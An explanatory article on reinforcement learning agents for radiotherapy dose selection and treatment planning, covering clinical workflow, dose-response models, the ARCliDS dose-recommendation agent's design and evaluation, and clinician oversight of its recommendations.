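# Reinforcement learning and clinician oversight in radiotherapy dosing and treatment planning

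## How a radiation dose is chosen and where a learning agent can enter

Radiotherapy treats cancer with ionizing radiation, which kills cells by damaging their DNA. More than half of people with cancer receive it at some point (Chow, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in radiation treatment planning*). The unit of absorbed dose is the gray (Gy). Most courses consist of several sessions, called fractions, so that healthy tissue can recover in between. This recovery is never complete, and tumours tend to be close to organs that tolerate little radiation, known as organs at risk, such as the spinal cord, the salivary glands or the rectum. A good treatment gives the tumour a lethal dose and the organs at risk as little as possible, but these two aims usually conflict.

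Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, tries actions and learns which ones earn the highest numerical reward. Researchers have trained agents to recommend a patient's dose, to operate the software that designs treatments, and to choose the treatment machine's settings directly. They expect a clinician to approve the results. Someone is already responsible for each of these decisions, and how useful the clinician's approval is depends partly on which one the agent takes over.

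### From prescription to treatment

For a patient with a throat tumour, a radiation oncologist, the physician in charge, writes a prescription that states the site, the technique, the total dose and the number of fractions. Radiation therapists, who position patients and run the machine, take a CT scan with the patient in the treatment position, and the oncologist outlines the tumour on that scan. The prescription and the tumour outline are the oncologist's sole responsibility under *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021), the American Association of Physicists in Medicine's minimum standard for checking plans. A planner (a dosimetrist or a medical physicist) may outline the organs at risk, but the oncologist reviews every outline. Software now drafts many of these outlines, and Chow calls this the most mature use of AI in the field.

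The oncologist also gives the planner a list of dose goals. *RadOncGym* (Miao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a public test environment for planning agents, uses a typical list for head-and-neck cancer. The most heavily irradiated 0.1 cubic centimetres should get no more than 45 Gy in the spinal cord and 50 Gy in the brainstem. Each parotid (a salivary gland) should average no more than 26 Gy. The main target is prescribed 70 Gy, and at least 99% of it should get 66.5 Gy or more. Planners often cannot meet every goal. The expert plans that Miao and colleagues used as a reference met only 73.7% of the individual goals. When a plan cannot meet them all, Xia and colleagues want the planner to agree on a compromise with the oncologist and record it.

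The oncologist then studies the finished plan and approves or rejects it. Before the first fraction, a medical physicist reviews it independently. The physicist checks that the plan matches the prescription and uses the right scan, that the machine can deliver it, and that a second dose calculation agrees to within 5%. The therapists run their own checklist. During treatment, a physicist or a delegate reviews the chart at least once every five fractions.

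These layers mostly test whether the plan matches the prescription. The guideline by Xia and colleagues does not cover which dose goals are best, and they leave the quality of an accepted plan to the oncologist. A prescription that is unwise but consistent could therefore pass the later checks. Their rule on changes during a course also matters for learning agents. If the oncologist changes the dose per fraction, the result counts as a new plan and goes through the full initial review, but a change to only the number of fractions needs just a note in the record.

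### Why planning is a loop

A modern treatment machine can rotate around the patient while dozens of metal leaves slide in and out to shape the beam. Nobody could choose all those settings by hand. Planners instead state the dose they want, and a program called the planning system searches for settings that come close. In simplified form, the program chooses beam intensities *x* that minimize

p₁ · miss₁ + p₂ · miss₂ + … ,

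where each "miss" measures how far the dose departs from one goal and each *p* is the priority of that goal. The dose follows from the intensities by *d = Ax*, where the matrix *A* holds the contribution of every small piece of beam to every point in the body.

The priorities are hard to set because they have no unit, and doubling the parotid's priority does not halve its dose. In the set-up of Miao and colleagues, the minimized function does not include the clinical limits, so the planner must solve the whole problem to find out whether a set of priorities respects them. Suppose the parotid receives 31 Gy. The planner raises its priority and runs the optimization again. The parotid's dose falls to 25 Gy, but the edge of the tumour next to it also loses dose, so the planner raises the target's priority, and so on.

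In *A Novel Machine Learning Model for Dose Prediction*, Jensen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) put each pass at 5 to 30 minutes for one kind of prostate plan, which limits how many options a planner can try. Jafar and Jia (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Intelligent Treatment Planning for Radiation Therapy*, describe a second loop, in which the oncologist and the physicist comment on the plan and the planner starts again. The planner's own loop takes hours, and these rounds of review can extend the work to days.

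The planner stops when the plan looks good enough, and that judgement varies with experience and the time available. Jafar and Jia cite an analysis of a large clinical trial in which 9.1% of patients had plans that unnecessarily raised their risk of complications by 10%. Physicians often accept such plans unknowingly because they have no better plan to compare them with.

### How clinicians put numbers on benefit and harm

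The standard summary of a plan is the dose-volume histogram, a curve that shows how much of an organ receives at least a given dose. A point at 26 Gy and 40% means that 40% of the organ gets 26 Gy or more. The curve doesn't show where in the organ the dose falls, so oncologists also look at the dose on the scan, slice by slice.

Models of treatment outcome need a single figure. The equivalent uniform dose is the dose that would have the same biological effect if every part of the organ received it equally. *Prostate cancer tumour control probability modelling for external beam radiotherapy* gives the general formula:

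gEUD = (Σ vᵢ Dᵢᵃ)^(1/a),

where vᵢ is the share of the volume that receives dose Dᵢ. The exponent *a* is positive for organs and negative for tumours. If half an organ gets 10 Gy and half gets 50 Gy, then *a* = 1 gives the plain average of 30 Gy. With *a* = 12, which suits an organ that a small hot spot can ruin, the answer is 47 Gy. A negative exponent makes cold spots count most: with *a* = −10, a tumour that gets 60 Gy except for a twentieth of its volume at 40 Gy has an equivalent uniform dose of only 52.5 Gy.

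The normal tissue complication probability, or NTCP, is the estimated chance of harming healthy tissue. The usual model calculates it from the equivalent uniform dose using an S-shaped curve. One parameter sets the dose at which half of patients would have the complication, and another sets the curve's steepness. *First clinical implementation of the Capri applicator*, a study of a device for internal radiotherapy, lists parameter values for rectal bleeding. With those values, an equivalent uniform dose of 60 Gy carries a risk of about 8%, and 70 Gy about 15%. The parameters come from data on past patients, and Ghislain, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Fractionation Scheduling for Radiotherapy Treatments with Reinforcement Learning, Tumor Growth Modeling*, caution that studies differ in what they count as the complication.

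The effect of a dose also depends on how the oncologist divides it. In the linear-quadratic model, the share of cells that survive one fraction of *d* gray is exp(−αd − βd²), with α and β describing the tissue. After *n* fractions the exponent is *n* times as large. Dividing it by α gives the biologically effective dose:

BED = nd(1 + d/(α/β)).

The biologically effective dose is the total dose that would kill the same share of cells if it arrived in infinitely small fractions. Fowler introduced the term in 1989, and his *21 years of Biologically Effective Dose* (2010) uses an α/β ratio of about 10 Gy for early-reacting tissue and 3 Gy for late-reacting tissue. Most tumours behave like early-reacting tissue. Late-reacting tissue accounts for the lasting injuries that appear long after treatment, and its low ratio means it is more sensitive to large fractions.

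If a tumour and late-reacting healthy tissue both receive the full dose from 30 fractions of 2 Gy, the tumour's BED is 60 × (1 + 2/10) = 72 Gy and the healthy tissue's is 60 × (1 + 2/3) = 100 Gy. In a modified course, the last 10 fractions are raised to 3 Gy each.

| Course | Physical dose | BED, tumour (α/β = 10) | BED, late-reacting tissue (α/β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 2 Gy | 60 Gy | 72 Gy | 100 Gy |
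| 20 × 2 Gy, then 10 × 3 Gy | 70 Gy | 87 Gy | about 127 Gy |

The biologically effective dose (BED) rises by 21% for the tumour and by more, 27%, for the late-reacting healthy tissue. Fowler warns against reading a BED as an ordinary dose. Converted back into 2 Gy fractions, the new course is equivalent to 72.5 Gy for the tumour and 76 Gy for the healthy tissue. Fowler says oncologists treating head-and-neck and lung cancers have come to accept about 70 Gy on that scale.

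Good planning can change this arithmetic by keeping organs at risk out of the full beam. An organ that gets half the dose goes from a BED of 40 Gy to about 49 Gy, a much smaller rise than the tumour's. The result also depends on the ratios, which are estimates. Fowler now prefers 20 Gy for lung tumours, which would shrink the tumour's gain from 15 Gy to 12.5 Gy. Prostate cancers are an exception because they respond more strongly to large fractions than the healthy tissue around them does.

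Tumour control probability (TCP) is the estimated chance that no cell capable of regrowing the tumour survives. If the expected number of survivors is *N*, the chance of having none is e^(−N). A gram of tumour holds roughly a billion cells. The best head-and-neck schedules in Fowler's modelling cut the number of cells by a factor of about 10¹¹, which would leave an expected 0.01 survivors in a one-gram tumour and a TCP near 99%. Cutting the number by a factor of only 10⁹ would leave one expected survivor and a TCP of 37%.

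### Two kinds of adaptation

In response-adaptive radiotherapy, oncologists change the dose partway through a course according to how the tumour and the patient are responding, judged from scans, blood markers and other measurements. *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making* (Niraula, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses records from a University of Michigan trial of this approach, in which lung cancer patients had 30 daily fractions. Over roughly the first two-thirds of the course, they received the equivalent of about 50 Gy in 2 Gy fractions. Physicians then adjusted the remaining fractions, up to an equivalent total of 92 Gy.

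Online adaptive radiotherapy adjusts the plan to changes in the patient's anatomy since the planning scan. The bladder may be fuller, or a tumour may have shrunk and an organ moved into its place. The staff take a new scan, redraw the contours and replan while the patient lies on the treatment table, which leaves them minutes for work that normally takes hours. The prescription stays the same, so a mistake puts the intended dose in the wrong place, whereas in response-adaptive treatment the intended dose itself may be wrong.

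### What an agent learns, and from what

Ghislain and colleagues offer a small and complete example of a reinforcement learning problem. Their patient is a simulated tumour on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. The state, meaning what the agent observes, is the number of healthy and cancerous cells. Once a day the agent takes an action: it gives 1, 2, 3 or 4 Gy. It then receives a reward,

r = (c − 5h)/100,000 − d/400,

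where *c* is the number of cancer cells killed, *h* the number of healthy cells killed and *d* the dose in gray. A policy is a rule that assigns a dose to each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest total reward over the whole course.

In that formula, killing one healthy cell cancels the reward for killing five cancer cells, and each gray of dose cancels the reward for killing 250. Ghislain and colleagues took the design from *Reinforcement Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Fractioning Automation*, by Moreau, François-Lavet and colleagues (2021), who had chosen their constants by experiment because they made training more stable. The balance between harm and benefit was therefore set to suit the algorithm. The reward also leaves out NTCP, which Ghislain and colleagues calculated afterwards to judge the schedules the agent had found. In a simulation whose biology the researchers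 had written themselves, those schedules reduced damage to healthy tissue by 10.7% to 49.1% compared with a standard course, depending on the organ.

Q-learning is one way to find a policy. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of all the reward still to come if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible from then on. After each simulated fraction it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

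s′ is the state of the tumour at the next fraction, and the maximum is taken over the doses available then. The learning rate η sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ, a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Once the estimates settle, the agent gives the dose with the highest Q. A table can hold the estimates when there are few states. Moreau and colleagues also gave their agent an image of the whole grid as its state, which required a neural network instead of a table.

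Q-learning compares every available action, so it suits a short list of doses. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly and can handle continuous choices. Moreau and colleagues used one such method to let the agent pick any dose from 1 to 5 Gy and any wait from 12 to 72 hours before the next fraction. Shaffer, Mudireddy and St‐Aubin (2026), in *A tandem reinforcement learning framework for localized prostate cancer treatment planning*, used another to position the leaves that shape the beam. Their network outputs an average position and a spread for each leaf. During training, the algorithm tries positions within that spread, calculates the dose and adjusts the network to favour choices that earned a higher reward than expected. It makes these adjustments in small steps so that one lucky trial cannot disrupt the whole policy.

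Learning by trial and error takes an enormous number of trials, most of them bad at first. This is harmless for agents that design plans, since a computer can calculate the dose from physics and a bad plan wastes only processing time. Choosing the dose requires predicting how a patient will respond, and no equation does that as accurately. Experimenting on patients by trial and error would be unethical, as Eckardt, Wendt and colleagues (2021) note in *Reinforcement Learning for Precision Oncology*, so researchers use simulated tumours or offline data, which are records of past decisions and outcomes. Some fit a model, called a learned simulator, to these records to predict how a patient's state would change after a given dose. The agent then practises on the model. Niraula and colleagues built theirs for lung cancer with detailed data on 67 patients.

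A record contains the outcome of only the dose that the patient received. Eckardt and colleagues add that the samples are small and that records often lack information that affected both the decision and the outcome. An agent can appear to perform very well in a learned simulator because it is exploiting the simulator's errors.

### Three places where an agent can act

The most consequential place for a learning agent to enter is the choice of dose. ARCliDS, an agent that recommends a new dose during treatment, gives a single number, the gray per fraction for the rest of the course. An oncologist can quickly compare it with usual practice, look at the predicted tumour control probability (TCP) and normal tissue complication probability (NTCP), and overrule it without special tools. But the oncologist cannot readily tell whether the predictions hold for this patient, because tumour control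 and late injury take months or years to show, and by then nobody can take the dose back. The physics review offers little protection. A new dose per fraction triggers a new plan and a new check, but the physicist checks only that the plan matches the new prescription.

Other agents do the planner's job without changing the prescription. The virtual treatment planner, an agent that adjusts planning priorities, works this way. So do the agents that Miao and colleagues tested, which set 12 priorities and observe the result after each optimization. The oncologist receives an ordinary plan with dose maps, dose-volume histograms and a list of goals met and missed, so an overdose to the spinal cord is visible before anyone is treated. A human planner can open the plan, read the priorities, change one and run the optimization again.

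The clinician needs to read the goals one by one because the agent's score may not show which violations matter most. Miao and colleagues average the violations of up to ten dose limits, in gray, with equal weight. Exceeding the spinal cord limit by 2 Gy therefore counts the same as exceeding a parotid limit by 2 Gy, although the first can paralyse a patient and the second causes a dry mouth.

Shaffer and colleagues' agent sets the machine directly, with no commercial optimizer in between. At each of 172 points along the machine's arc, it chooses 52 leaf positions and a beam output, for a total of 9,116 numbers, and it produces a plan in about six seconds. No clinician could judge a plan by reading those numbers, but the resulting dose can be inspected as in any other plan, and a physicist can recalculate it by a second method and measure what the machine delivers. Clinicians no longer see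 the priorities, however, because Shaffer and colleagues wrote the trade-off into the reward before training, with a weight of 50 for the target and 20 each for the bladder and the rectum. An oncologist who wanted to spare one patient's rectum more could not raise its priority, and would have to send the case back to a conventional planning system or ask for a retrained agent.

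## ARCliDS, an agent that recommends a new dose during treatment

ARCliDS grew out of an agent that Tseng and others at the University of Michigan built in 2017. They wanted to know whether it could learn to adjust the dose partway through treatment, as oncologists had done in the university's lung cancer trial. *The Role of Machine Learning in Knowledge-Based Response-Adapted Radiotherapy* (Tseng, Luo and colleagues, 2018) describes how the agent worked. The state was nine numbers per patient: the doses to the tumour and the healthy lung, four proteins in the blood and three measurements from PET scans. The action was a dose for each remaining fraction, from 1 to 5 Gy in steps of 0.1 Gy.

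The group had records of 114 patients, too few to train the neural networks directly. Moreau and colleagues describe a method with three steps. One network generated synthetic patients to enlarge the data. A second learned from the enlarged data how a patient's state changes during treatment. A deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table) was then trained using the second network as a simulator.

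On 34 test patients, the agent's doses typically differed from the clinicians' by 0.5 Gy per fraction. Tseng and colleagues rated 17 of its recommendations good, 4 bad and 13 "potentially good". They rated 19 of the clinicians' decisions good and 15 bad, with none "potentially good" because the outcomes of those treatments are known. No one gave the agent's doses, so their effects are unknown, and this problem affects every result for ARCliDS.

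### From a patient's record to a predicted outcome

Niraula and colleagues built ARCliDS for two cancers. Lung patients receive 20 fractions as planned, and the agent then recommends the dose per fraction for the last 10. Liver patients receive three large fractions, followed by a month's break. Those fit for more treatment then receive two more fractions, and the agent recommends the dose of each. The group had 117 lung patients and 292 liver patients, but complete detailed measurements for only 67 and 71, respectively. *ARCliDS* (Niraula, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a preprint of the same study, adds that only 41 of those 71 liver patients had received adaptive treatment.

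The detailed records contained 297 measurements per lung patient and 110 per liver patient. The group cut each list to 13 with a statistical search for measurements that provide information about the outcomes that no other measurement does. The lung list consists of the doses to the tumour and the lung, three blood protein measures, three PET scan measures, three gene variants and two microRNAs (short molecules that regulate genes). The liver list is closer to what an oncologist would normally look at, and includes age, cirrhosis, general fitness, and the number and volume of the tumours.

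With 297 candidates and 67 patients, some measurements will look predictive by chance. The group's lists of measurements for lung cancer have also changed a good deal. The first agent used nine measurements, and the version described in *Quantum deep reinforcement learning for clinical decision support in oncology* (Niraula, Jamaluddin and colleagues, 2021) used five. Only the two doses appear in all three lists.

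ARCliDS then predicts what a proposed dose would do. A transition function calculates the equivalent uniform dose at the end of the course from its value at the time of the decision:

g_end = g_mid × [1 + (n₂/n₁) × (d₂/d₁) × (d₂ + α/β)/(d₁ + α/β)].

Here n₁ and d₁ are the number and size of the fractions already given, and n₂ and d₂ are those still to come. Suppose a tumour has received 40 Gy in 20 fractions of 2 Gy. With α/β = 10 Gy, ten more fractions of 3 Gy bring it to 40 × (1 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 13/12) = 72.5 Gy. For the lung, Niraula and colleagues use an α/β of 4 Gy, so a lung dose of 10 Gy at the time of the decision would become 18.75 Gy, compared with 15 Gy if the fractions had stayed at 2 Gy. The liver version has an extra term for very large fractions.

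All the other measurements stay as the clinic recorded them, so a new dose can affect the simulated patient only through two numbers. Earlier versions also tried to predict how blood proteins and scans would change, but the group dropped this to reduce modelling error.

The last component, the outcome estimator, estimates TCP and NTCP from the 13 measurements. It uses graph neural networks, which pass information only between measurements that the earlier statistical search had linked. The NTCP covers one complication for each cancer. For lung cancer, it is pneumonitis (inflammation caused by radiation) of grade 2 or higher, and for liver cancer, it is a rise of at least two points on the Child-Pugh scale of liver function. Niraula and colleagues acknowledge that oncologists also have to protect the heart in lung cancer and sometimes the intestine in liver cancer, but ARCliDS considers neither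 organ.

### Why the researchers fixed the direction of the dose response

At first, the group used a single network for each outcome, which learned the effect of dose from the records. For patients with either cancer, this version could predict that complications became less likely as the dose rose. An agent trained on such a simulator would learn to give some patients the highest dose available, because that dose would appear both more effective and safer.

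In the liver records, the patients whose healthy liver received the most radiation had no liver toxicity. Niraula and colleagues explain that some patients start with poor liver function and suffer harm at doses that others tolerate. If doctors had given these patients less radiation for that reason, the records would link low doses with injury (confounding by indication), and a network trained on the records could learn that link.

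The group therefore forced both probabilities to follow a rising S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(g − μ)/T)).

The papers print the exponent without the minus sign, which would make the curve fall when T is positive. Two networks supply μ, the equivalent uniform dose at which the probability is one half, and T, which sets how gradually the curve rises. Both values depend on the patient's other measurements, so two patients can have quite different curves, but neither curve can fall as the dose increases.

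This removed a dangerous error, but it also means that the assumption that more dose controls more tumours came from the researchers rather than from ARCliDS's data. Randomized trials of higher lung doses give some reason to doubt that assumption. The data still determine where each curve lies and how steep it is, and therefore whether an extra half gray is worth giving.

### How well the outcome models predict

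Niraula and colleagues tested the outcome models on ten different splits of the patients, each time training on 80% and making predictions for the other 20%. They report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that the model assigns a higher probability to a patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The table gives the average and standard deviation over the ten splits.

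| Outcome | Single network | With the rising curve |
|---|---|---|
| Lung, tumour control | 0.77 ± 0.14 | 0.73 ± 0.15 |
| Lung, pneumonitis | 0.73 ± 0.18 | 0.79 ± 0.17 |
| Liver, tumour control | 0.72 ± 0.31 | 0.74 ± 0.27 |
| Liver, toxicity | 0.81 ± 0.14 | 0.68 ± 0.24 |

The averages are respectable, but the spread is very wide because the test groups were tiny. Each lung test group had a fifth of the 67 patients, or about 13 people, of whom about three would have had pneumonitis. Only one of the adaptive liver patients had a tumour that treatment failed to control. The researchers added three more failures from patients outside the adaptive arm, but each test group still had only about one. The score for liver tumour control therefore depended largely on where the model ranked a single tumour.

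Clinicians would probably care more about how many injuries the models miss. At cut-offs derived from the training data, the lung model with the rising curve missed on average 50% of the pneumonitis cases, and the liver model missed 75% of the toxicity cases.

Even a high score here would not show whether the agent can predict how the same patient would do at 2 Gy and at 3 Gy, which it must do to choose a dose. The test compares different patients, each at the dose they received. Niraula and colleagues similarly explain that the rising curve did not improve the scores overall because they designed it for individual patients but tested it on a population. Each record covers only one dose, so these data cannot show whether the curve is right for an individual patient.

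### Ten thousand synthetic patients

Like its predecessor, ARCliDS trained on synthetic patients. The group generated 10,000 for each cancer with a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other, one to generate patients and the other to distinguish them from real ones. The synthetic patients did not match the real ones very closely. On a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap, the synthetic and real lung patients differed by 0.60 in tumour dose and by 0.43 in lung dose.

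Niraula and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, and that training on patients spread evenly over all possible values would have worked as well but required more computing. They are right about the training, because the synthetic patients only provide starting points. The group considered having the network generate outcomes too, but concluded that the data were too few and too unbalanced. The simulator supplied each synthetic patient's TCP and NTCP instead, so the 10,000 synthetic patients added nothing to what the 67 lung patients had shown about the effects of radiation.

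The group then trained five agents for each cancer, each on 4,000 randomly chosen synthetic patients. For every patient, a program used the simulator to try all the doses on the list, from 1.5 to 4 Gy per fraction for the lung and from 1 to 15 Gy for the liver, and stored the rewards. A double deep Q-network learned to predict the value of each dose from the patient's state. "Double" means that one network picks the dose with the highest predicted value and another estimates that dose's value. A single network doing both would tend to pick doses whose value it had overestimated.

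Because the physician makes only one decision, the group ended each training episode after one step. In principle, one could therefore find the recommended dose by running the simulator at every dose and choosing the one with the highest reward. Niraula and colleagues describe the agent's computational task as learning the simulator. Its recommendations can be no better than the simulator and the reward.

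The oncologist sees the result on a chart with TCP on one axis and NTCP on the other. The chart shows the predicted outcome for each dose, marks the recommended dose and colours the background by reward. Histograms show where the patient's measurements lie among those of past patients, which could reveal an unusual case.

The chart also displays uncertainty, calculated from the disagreement among five models. But the models were all trained on the same patients, so their predictions can agree and still be wrong. In their published plots, Niraula and colleagues also colour each recommendation by its Q-value and suggest reading it as the agent's confidence. A Q-value is a forecast of reward, so it will be low for a patient with a poor outlook even if one dose is clearly the best. It can also be high when the simulator was trained on hardly any similar patients.

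### What the reward trades

The basic reward is

r = TCP × (1 − NTCP).

Tseng and colleagues call this quantity uncomplicated tumour control. If control and complications were independent, it would be the patient's chance of tumour control without complications. It implicitly sets how much extra tumour control makes up for a given increase in complication risk. At a TCP of 0.60 and an NTCP of 0.15, the reward is 0.51. If the NTCP rises by one percentage point to 0.16, the TCP must rise by about 0.71 points, to 0.607, to keep the reward the same.

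In general the rate is TCP/(1 − NTCP), so it varies with the patient. At the same NTCP, it is 1.06 for a patient with a TCP of 0.90 and 0.35 for one with a TCP of 0.30. The agent therefore accepts a given risk of injury for a smaller gain if the tumour is hard to control. Some oncologists might do the same, but others might prefer to spare a patient the risk when there is little to gain.

The formula also gives zero to every outcome other than tumour control without complications. A patient whose tumour is gone but who developed pneumonitis counts the same as one whose tumour was never controlled, though few patients would probably consider those outcomes equally bad.

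Niraula and colleagues add bonuses that often matter more than the formula itself, which never exceeds 1. For lung cancer, a dose earns 1 extra point if the TCP is above 50% and the NTCP below 50%, or 2 extra points if the TCP is above 70% and the NTCP below 17.2%. Consider two doses for the same patient:

| Predicted outcome | Basic reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP 71%, NTCP 17% | 0.59 | 2 | 2.59 |
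| TCP 80%, NTCP 18% | 0.66 | 1 | 1.66 |

The second dose scores higher under the basic formula. With the bonuses, the agent recommends the first, which lowers complication risk by one point but also lowers tumour control by nine. The predicted probabilities are so uncertain that a model could easily put a patient on the wrong side of the threshold.

The 17.2% limit comes from the Michigan trial, which capped the estimated risk of pneumonitis at that level. The exchange rate between tumour control and complications seems to have no clinical origin. Several of the authors took part in the clinical trials, and one contributed clinical advice and evaluated the software. But Niraula and colleagues describe no step in which clinicians or patients said how much tumour control they would give up to avoid a complication. They justify the formula on the grounds that its value is highest when control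 is certain and complications are impossible.

The group came closest to consulting clinicians in 2017, though only indirectly. With the basic formula, the first agent tended to recommend lower doses than the clinicians had given, and typically differed from them by 0.76 Gy per fraction. The researchers then put more weight on tumour control. Tseng and colleagues give a reward equivalent to TCP × (1 − 0.8 × NTCP) when the NTCP is below 17.2%, and zero when it is above. At the point used earlier, a 0.55-point rise in TCP is now enough to offset a one-point rise in NTCP, down from 0.71 points. The typical difference from the clinicians fell to 0.5 Gy. In effect, the researchers inferred preferences from past decisions by adjusting the values until the agent's doses resembled the clinicians'. ARCliDS returned to the basic formula.

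For the liver, the group originally wanted a TCP above 90% and an NTCP below 25%, but the agent could not reach this goal with the simulator's curves. The group settled for a TCP above 50% and an NTCP below 50%, so the agent can earn the bonus even when the predicted complication risk is 45%.

### Scoring recommendations without a right answer

*Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care*, a 2026 review, lists careful off-policy evaluation among the conditions for using such agents in the clinic. Niraula and colleagues used two simpler measures. One is the root-mean-square difference between the recommended dose and the dose the clinicians chose, an average that gives large gaps more weight. It was 0.61 Gy per fraction for the lung, or about 6 Gy over the last ten fractions, and 2.96 Gy per fraction for the liver.

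A small gap is reassuring only where the clinicians chose well. The gap was 0.66 Gy for lung patients who did well and 0.55 Gy for those who did badly, so the agent was slightly closer to the decisions that had turned out badly. The group compared ARCliDS only with a version of it that lacked the rising curve. A rule that gives everyone the average dose would have been a useful comparison, because it might also come close to the clinicians' decisions.

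The other measure takes account of what happened to the patient and assumes that more dose always raises both TCP and NTCP.

| What happened to the patient | "Good" recommendation | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour controlled, no complication | Within 10% of the maximum dose from the clinicians' choice | "Not sure" |
| Tumour not controlled, no complication | Higher dose | "Bad" |
| Tumour controlled, complication | Lower dose | "Bad" |
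| Tumour not controlled, complication | Lower dose | "Bad" |

The 10% window is 0.4 Gy per fraction for the lung and 1.5 Gy for the liver. The published text misprints two of the lung results, so the lung percentages do not add up to 100%. The counts in the supplement by Niraula and colleagues show that the "not sure" share is 31% overall, not 13%, and 64% among patients who did well, not 82%.

| | Lung (67 patients) | Liver (64 tumour sites) |
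|---|---|---|
| Good outcome, "good" | 12 of 33 (36%) | 27 of 54 (50%) |
| Good outcome, "not sure" | 21 of 33 (64%) | 27 of 54 (50%) |
| Bad outcome, "good" | 25 of 34 (74%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Bad outcome, "bad" | 9 of 34 (26%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |

In the abstract, Niraula and colleagues describe these results as reproducing 36% and 50% of the good clinical decisions and improving 74% and 30% of the bad ones. "Improving" is too strong, because the scheme records only the direction of the change. A tiny increase counts as much as a large one, and an increase that controls the tumour but injures the lung still counts as good. When the patient did well, no recommendation can count as bad, however far it is from the dose that worked.

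Two features of the test also favour ARCliDS. First, the scheme assumes the same rising relation that is built into the model, which gives the model an advantage. Without the rising curve, the scores were worse, and the share of bad recommendations for patients with bad outcomes was 41% for the lung and 90% for the liver. Second, the agents had indirectly learned from the 67 lung patients they were tested on, because the final outcome models that supplied their rewards had learned from all 67 patients and their outcomes. The group describes these patients as a validation set because the agents themselves had trained only on synthetic patients.

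Niraula and colleagues tested the 2021 version on 174 new patients from RTOG 0617, a multi-centre lung cancer trial, and had to fill in some measurements that the trial lacked. Their paper is mainly about choosing the dose on a quantum computer, which made little difference.

| Patients | "Good" | "Bad" | "Unsure" | Patients who actually did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 used for training | 58–61% | 16–19% | 22–24% | 49% |
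| 174 from outside | 41–45% | 43–46% | 12–13% | 26% |

The ranges cover three variants of the agent. Niraula and colleagues compare the "good" column with the last column and conclude that the agent could improve treatment by at least about 10%, but the two columns measure different things. A clinician's decision counts as good only if the patient was cured without a complication, while the agent's recommendation often has only to move the dose in the approved direction.

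Only the 74% of outside patients who did badly could receive a recommendation rated "bad", so it is fairer to calculate the rate among them. Bad recommendations made up 43% to 46% of the total, or about six in ten for those patients. By the group's own scheme, the agent moved their dose in the wrong direction more often than a coin toss would have. Niraula and colleagues report no outside test of ARCliDS itself in the 2023 paper.

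The liver results look poor even without new patients. Seven of the ten recommendations in cases with bad outcomes were bad. Since only one adaptively treated tumour had escaped control, at least nine of the ten cases involved liver toxicity, for which the scheme requires a lower dose. ARCliDS therefore recommended the same or a higher dose in at least six cases of liver toxicity.

Niraula and colleagues acknowledge this and offer several reasons. The agent chose from a much wider range of doses than for the lung, so the data were sparser. With only one local failure and seven patients with toxicity, the models had few bad outcomes to learn from, and the standard corrections for unbalanced data did not fix this. The resulting curves were too flat. Most of the patients who did badly had received lower doses than those who did well, which contradicts the assumed relation between dose and outcome.

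That last reason may explain much of the pattern. If clinicians had already lowered the dose for fragile patients, an agent that has flat curves and poorly distinguishes those patients from others will tend to recommend a dose closer to the usual one, which for them is an increase. An oncologist who knew about the poor liver function might well catch the mistake, and the next section describes what clinicians did when they saw such recommendations.

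### Agents trained entirely on simulated tumours

Other researchers avoid the shortage of records by writing their own models of the biology. Moreau and colleagues mention an early agent, developed this way, that chose among doses of 2.5, 3 and 3.5 Gy. Ghislain and colleagues report the most striking results. The reductions they report in damage to healthy tissue are percentage-point differences between two modelled complication probabilities.

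| Simulated site | Standard course | Agent's course | NTCP, standard | NTCP, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectum | 51 Gy in 28 fractions | 26 Gy in 8 fractions | 10.7% | 0.006% |
| Head and neck | 59 Gy in 30 fractions | 34 Gy in 10 fractions | 80.4% | 31.3% |
| Lung | 57 Gy in 29 fractions | 35 Gy in 11 fractions | 99.4% | 61.9% |

The smallest reduction, 10.7% for the rectum, thus means that the complication almost completely disappeared. The 37.5% reduction for the lung is measured against a standard course that gives nearly every patient symptomatic pneumonitis. In the Michigan records, 16 of 67 lung patients had pneumonitis of grade 2 or higher, and many of them had received more radiation. Ghislain and colleagues deliberately set one parameter of the complication model far below the published values, which gives small hot spots a lot of weight. They also treat everything on the grid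 outside the target as the healthy organ.

The agent achieves its gains by curing the tumour with about half the usual dose. This works because the simulated tumour has about 9,500 cells when treatment begins, while a gram of real tumour has about a billion. A dose of 26 Gy in 8 fractions would leave roughly a thousand living cells in a one-gram tumour, using the survival parameters that Ghislain and colleagues chose for rectal cancer and ignoring regrowth. The agent also receives a daily count of the remaining cancer cells, which no scan can provide, and treatment ends when the last one dies.

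Figures like these show that the algorithm can find a good schedule when someone gives it the rules. They help researchers compare algorithms and find faults in a reward before using patient data. They do not estimate how much harm a patient would avoid, and they can change greatly with the assumptions. When Ghislain and colleagues lowered the lung tumour's sensitivity parameter α from 0.325 to 0.25, and β in proportion, the agent still cured every tumour, but the NTCP rose from 61.9% to 97.7%.

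The agent cured none of its simulated patients with a very resistant rectal tumour. It gave them an average of 63 Gy over 42 fractions, with an NTCP of 32%. Retraining it on that tumour raised the dose to 75 Gy and the NTCP to 58%, but it still cured no patients. The agent could only choose doses, so it could not stop treatment or hand the case to a doctor.

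## What clinicians did with the agent's dose recommendations

Whether clinicians would catch errors like those in the liver recommendations depends on how they use the software, which Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) studied in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*. Thirteen physicians and residents (doctors in specialist training) at Moffitt Cancer Center and the University of Michigan chose doses for past patients, first alone and then with ARCliDS. Nine of them assessed eight lung patients each, and eight assessed nine liver patients each. Four did both, so there were 17 completed evaluations and 144 pairs of unassisted and assisted decisions.

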